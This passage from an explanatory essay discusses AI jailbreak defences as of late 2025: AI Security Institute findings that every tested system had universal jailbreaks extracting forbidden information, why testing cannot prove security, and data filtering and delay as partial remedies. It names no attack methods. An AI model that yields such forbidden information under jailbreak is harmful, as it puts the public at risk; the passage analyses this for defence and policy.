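By the end of 2025, no company had publicly demonstrated a fix for jailbreaks. The AI Security Institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system whose safeguards it tested. These reliably extracted forbidden information about as accurate as that from a similarly capable model without safeguards. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes the same findings as "huge strides", but adds that every system remained vulnerable to some form of bypass. Both descriptions are accurate, because jailbreaks had become harder to find but still existed.

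Even if attacks succeeded against every system tested, this would show only that none of those systems was secure, not that a secure one is impossible. Testing can't prove that a particular system is secure either, because a single jailbreak would refute the claim however many earlier attempts had failed. A convincing case for security would need a reason to believe that all attacks of some broad kind must fail, and Wolf and colleagues' theorem suggests that refusal training alone won't provide one.

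The most direct way around that theorem is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. Kolter described refusal training as plastering over what a model has learned without erasing it. The AI Security Institute reported early evidence that removing certain harmful material before training can prevent a model from acquiring harmful capabilities while preserving harmless ones, but it was unclear how precise or effective this would be in practice. The method would also not prevent harms that require only general skills, such as the use of persuasive writing for fraud.

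The institute does not expect safeguards to prevent all misuse. It argues that strong protection on the most capable systems can still delay when a dangerous capability becomes cheap and widely available, which gives governments and others time to prepare. The delay is temporary because models of a given capability have tended to become cheaper to develop, and not everyone who builds one will protect it. Whether the delay is long enough to be useful depends on what defenders do with it, which jailbreak success rates do not measure.
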